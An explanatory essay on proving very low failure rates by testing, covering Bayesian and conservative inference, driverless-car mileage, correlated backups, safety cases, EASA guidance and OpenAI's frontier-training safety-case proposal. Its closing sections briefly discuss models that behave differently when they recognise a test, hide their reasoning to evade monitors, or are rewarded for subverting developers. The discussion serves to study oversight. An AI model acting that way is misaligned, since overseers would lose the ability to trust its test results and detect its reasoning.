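By the rule of three, a tester needs three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to support a limit of one failure per billion hours at 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an even stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. One such system would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be about 114 years.

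These times depend on how fast the system receives inputs in use. A flight computer handles about ten a second, so a test can hardly run faster than real use. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, testing to the same requirement takes only 1.3 years. This applies to c12 when it plans one operating list a day. But a hospital doesn't have enough real lists, so most of the tests would use simulated lists, and the result would depend on how closely those resemble real ones.

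Repairing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure probability fell from 98% per input after one repair to under 0.08% after six. Even if this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the rest become harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

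A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the earlier record doesn't fully apply to the repaired program. This is a greater problem for neural networks, because retraining can change every weight.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record supports if the tester starts with no other knowledge. With a prior that represents complete ignorance, a program that has run for T hours without failing has a probability of

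T / (T + t)

of running for another t hours without failing. That is 50% for a period as long as the test and 9% for one ten times as long.

### How many miles driverless cars have driven

Fatal car crashes are more common than the failures that aviation regulators worry about, but still rare enough to make testing difficult. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

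Paddock told Automotive Fleet that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles when the study came out in 2016. In February 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. That is still short of 275 million, and at least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved Waymo cars. Other vehicles seem to have caused both crashes, but the human figure counts deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to include these two. Two deaths in 200 million miles give a 95% upper bound of about 3.1 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. With only two deaths in total, the fleet would need about 580 million miles to bring that bound down to the human rate.

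The evidence on injuries is much better because injuries are far more common. In Waymo's own analysis of 127 million miles driven up to September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. But the miles come from several versions of the software and mostly from cities with little snow, so they provide less evidence about the latest version in a Minnesota winter.

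### Backups that fail together

Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining parts that are each moderately reliable. Suppose three programs decide every output by majority vote, and each is wrong on one input in a million. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on about three inputs in a trillion.

Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify this assumption of independence for software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Networks trained on the same data can also share weaknesses, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did on distorted pictures.

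Even a long test may not reveal that programs tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. A tester who then assumed that the programs fail independently would underestimate the true rate of joint failure by a factor of more than 300.

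Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a safer way to multiply probabilities. They consider a complicated system with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Whether the complicated system fails on a random input is independent of whether the backup has a fault, because the backup either has one or doesn't, regardless of the input. Therefore,

P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(backup has a fault)

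If the main system fails on one input in 1,000 and the backup has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is at most one in 100,000. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes these true probabilities, which nobody knows, from an assessor's estimates based on the evidence. An assessor who multiplies the estimates must check that the doubts about the two systems are unrelated, because the product is too low if both designs rely on the same mistaken specification.

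### How prior grounds and tests combine

The 1% in this example can't come from testing alone. It also needs evidence such as a proof, an inspection of the code or weights, or the record of similar systems. Bayes' theorem shows how to combine this evidence with test results.

Suppose an assessor gives a system a 50% chance of never failing and assumes that it otherwise fails at a known rate p. After n independent tests without a failure,

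P(never fails) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − p)ⁿ)

| Failure rate if the system can fail | After 1,000 clean tests | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 99.995% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50.25% | 52.5% | 99.995% |

The first 1,000 tests are informative in the top row because a system with that failure rate would pass them all only 37% of the time. A system with the bottom row's failure rate would pass them all 99% of the time, so passing them hardly changes the assessor's opinion. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next million uses is 27% in the top row and about 50% in the bottom row, although failures in the bottom row would be much less frequent.

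The 50% also needs a justification. It might be reasonable for a short program that someone has tried to prove correct, but hardly for a network that reads scans. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose method has produced n products, all satisfactory. If the assessor starts out knowing nothing about the method, the probability that the next product is satisfactory is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Adding this record to a long clean test strengthens the case for a product, but Littlewood and Strigini don't expect a dramatic improvement. The assessor must also avoid counting evidence twice, for example by using the same clean tests to choose the prior and then to update it.

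### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as a 50% chance that the system never fails. It then gives the worst result that any prior consistent with that statement could produce.

Under this 50% prior, the chance of a failure on the next input after n clean tests is at most about 0.28/n. A system with a high failure rate would probably have failed in the tests, and one with a very low rate will seldom fail next time, so the chance is greatest at an intermediate rate, about 1.28/n. For 1,000 tests the bound is 0.028%, only slightly above the 0.027% that follows from assuming a rate of one in 1,000.

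The chance of passing another n cases is at least 83%, compared with 50% under complete ignorance, and the chance of passing another 10n is at least 59%, compared with 9%. But the guaranteed probability that the system never fails stays at 50% no matter how many tests it passes, because its failure rate could always be too low for the tests to detect.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how to treat an expert's partial confidence. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on at most one input in 100,000. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the overall chance of failure is just over 1%. A thousand tests without a failure reduce this worst-case chance to about one in 73,000. The tests nearly eliminate the possibility that the expert is badly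 wrong, and the expert's evidence covers failure rates too low for 1,000 tests to detect.

In 2020, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied conservative inference to self-driving cars. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver would need about 69 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human. An assessor who starts out 50% sure would need about 273 million miles, almost as many as with no prior.

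### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A test with no failures is more informative if the tester can see how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues used this information to estimate risks across far more requests than they tested. A language model normally chooses each token at random from probabilities it calculates. Even if the model never gives a particular harmful answer in a test, the tester can calculate that answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For harmful behaviour that can take many forms, the tester can estimate the probability by running the same request repeatedly.

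Jones and colleagues gave each request the score −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability of a harmful response. The score rises with p. They assumed that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −ln p for the most dangerous request by about the same number, which is 2 in this made-up example.

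| Requests | Highest p | −log₁₀ p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a trillion | 12 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3% | 1.5 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 18% | 0.75 | Forecast |

A tester who saw only the first 1,000 responses would probably see nothing harmful, but the forecast shows a risk of harmful responses after a million. Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts by fitting the line to a small set of requests and comparing the forecast with the risk measured on a much larger set. They predicted behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. The forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of requests, and most came within a factor of ten of the measured risk.

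Small errors in the line can still change the forecast a lot. If the number in the example were 1.5 instead of 2, the forecast for a million requests would fall from 18% to under 2%. A failure with a separate cause may not lie on the line at all. For example, the altered c12 that fails only after eight particular item sizes has no near misses. Users can also change the requests. Once someone finds a prompt that causes a failure, thousands of others may copy it, as Go players could with the ring attack on KataGo.

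Successful forecasts over three orders of magnitude are good evidence for the method within that range, but they don't establish that the line continues for another three. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to reliability models for ordinary software. Experiments can show that a model works at moderate failure rates, but nobody can run enough tests to confirm it at extremely low ones.

### Claims, arguments and remaining doubts

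An assurance case sets out how different kinds of evidence support a claim. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

For example, a hospital might claim that c12 will leave it short of theatre sessions on at most one day in 1,000. It could argue that c12 packed 3,000 past lists without a shortage and that future lists will resemble them. The test log supports the first part, and records of how operations have changed support the second. Someone then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A planned clinic for ten-minute operations would be one, because c12 packs small items badly. The hospital could answer this doubt by sending those lists to Best Fit, or record it as unresolved and decide whether to accept the risk.

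This structure makes gaps easier to find, but it doesn't measure how strong the whole argument is. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed ways to calculate confidence in such arguments and found that each could give implausible results. Even a small doubt about the argument can dominate the overall chance of failure. If an argument for a failure rate of one in a billion has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the system would fail once in 1,000 uses if it were wrong, the overall chance of failure is about one in 100,000.

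### Aviation guidance and OpenAI's proposal

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in a 2024 concept paper and proposed more formal rules in November 2025. In the guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a model may operate and show that the data represent those conditions. They must also estimate how well the model generalises, test its stability, and check it again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware. In flight, the system should detect when inputs fall outside the approved conditions. The concept paper covers models that assist or work with people, and excludes reinforcement learning and models that continue learning in use.

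These limits are sensible because they don't require a learned model to have a level of reliability that nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the surrounding system so that its safety doesn't depend on that level of reliability. They cite a British nuclear guideline that didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If the system must fail less often than that, separate protection has to provide the additional reliability.

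OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. EASA's concept paper excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge in complex ways.

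The proposed case must cover three kinds of protection: training that discourages misaligned behaviour, containment that keeps the model away from outside systems, and live monitoring. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another team member looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and a new security flaw that may invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

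The dissent report and the plan for invalidated cases are the best parts of the proposal, because they assign someone to find defeaters and set out what happens when one appears. EASA's guidance has a clearer technical target, because an aircraft function has a defined job and operating conditions, while a general-purpose agent in training may try things that nobody listed. OpenAI's protections therefore do more to limit the damage from unexpected behaviour than to predict it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later deployment inside or outside the company.

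OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also states that frontier training should have no live internet access. In December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability thresholds. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this requirement.

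### Criticisms of safety cases

The most serious objection is that the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in flight and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. More than 40% of the hazards they listed were left unresolved, and nobody dealt with them properly.

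*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers have adapted safety cases from older safety-critical industries. One difficulty is that frontier developers know less than those industries usually do about how their products can fail, and have shorter records of failures to learn from. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI asks developers in its guidelines to track this, but the tracking may miss cases too.

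Outside assessors can reduce the conflict of interest if they have enough access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of the four, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. If one claim is flawed, the others still provide partial protection only if they don't share the flaw. For example, a model that hides its reasoning could both pass the tests and avoid detection in internal use.

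Zvi welcomes the assessments but argues that the access is less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its published reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how a removal affects its conclusions, but readers have to rely on Apollo's judgment about evidence they can't see.
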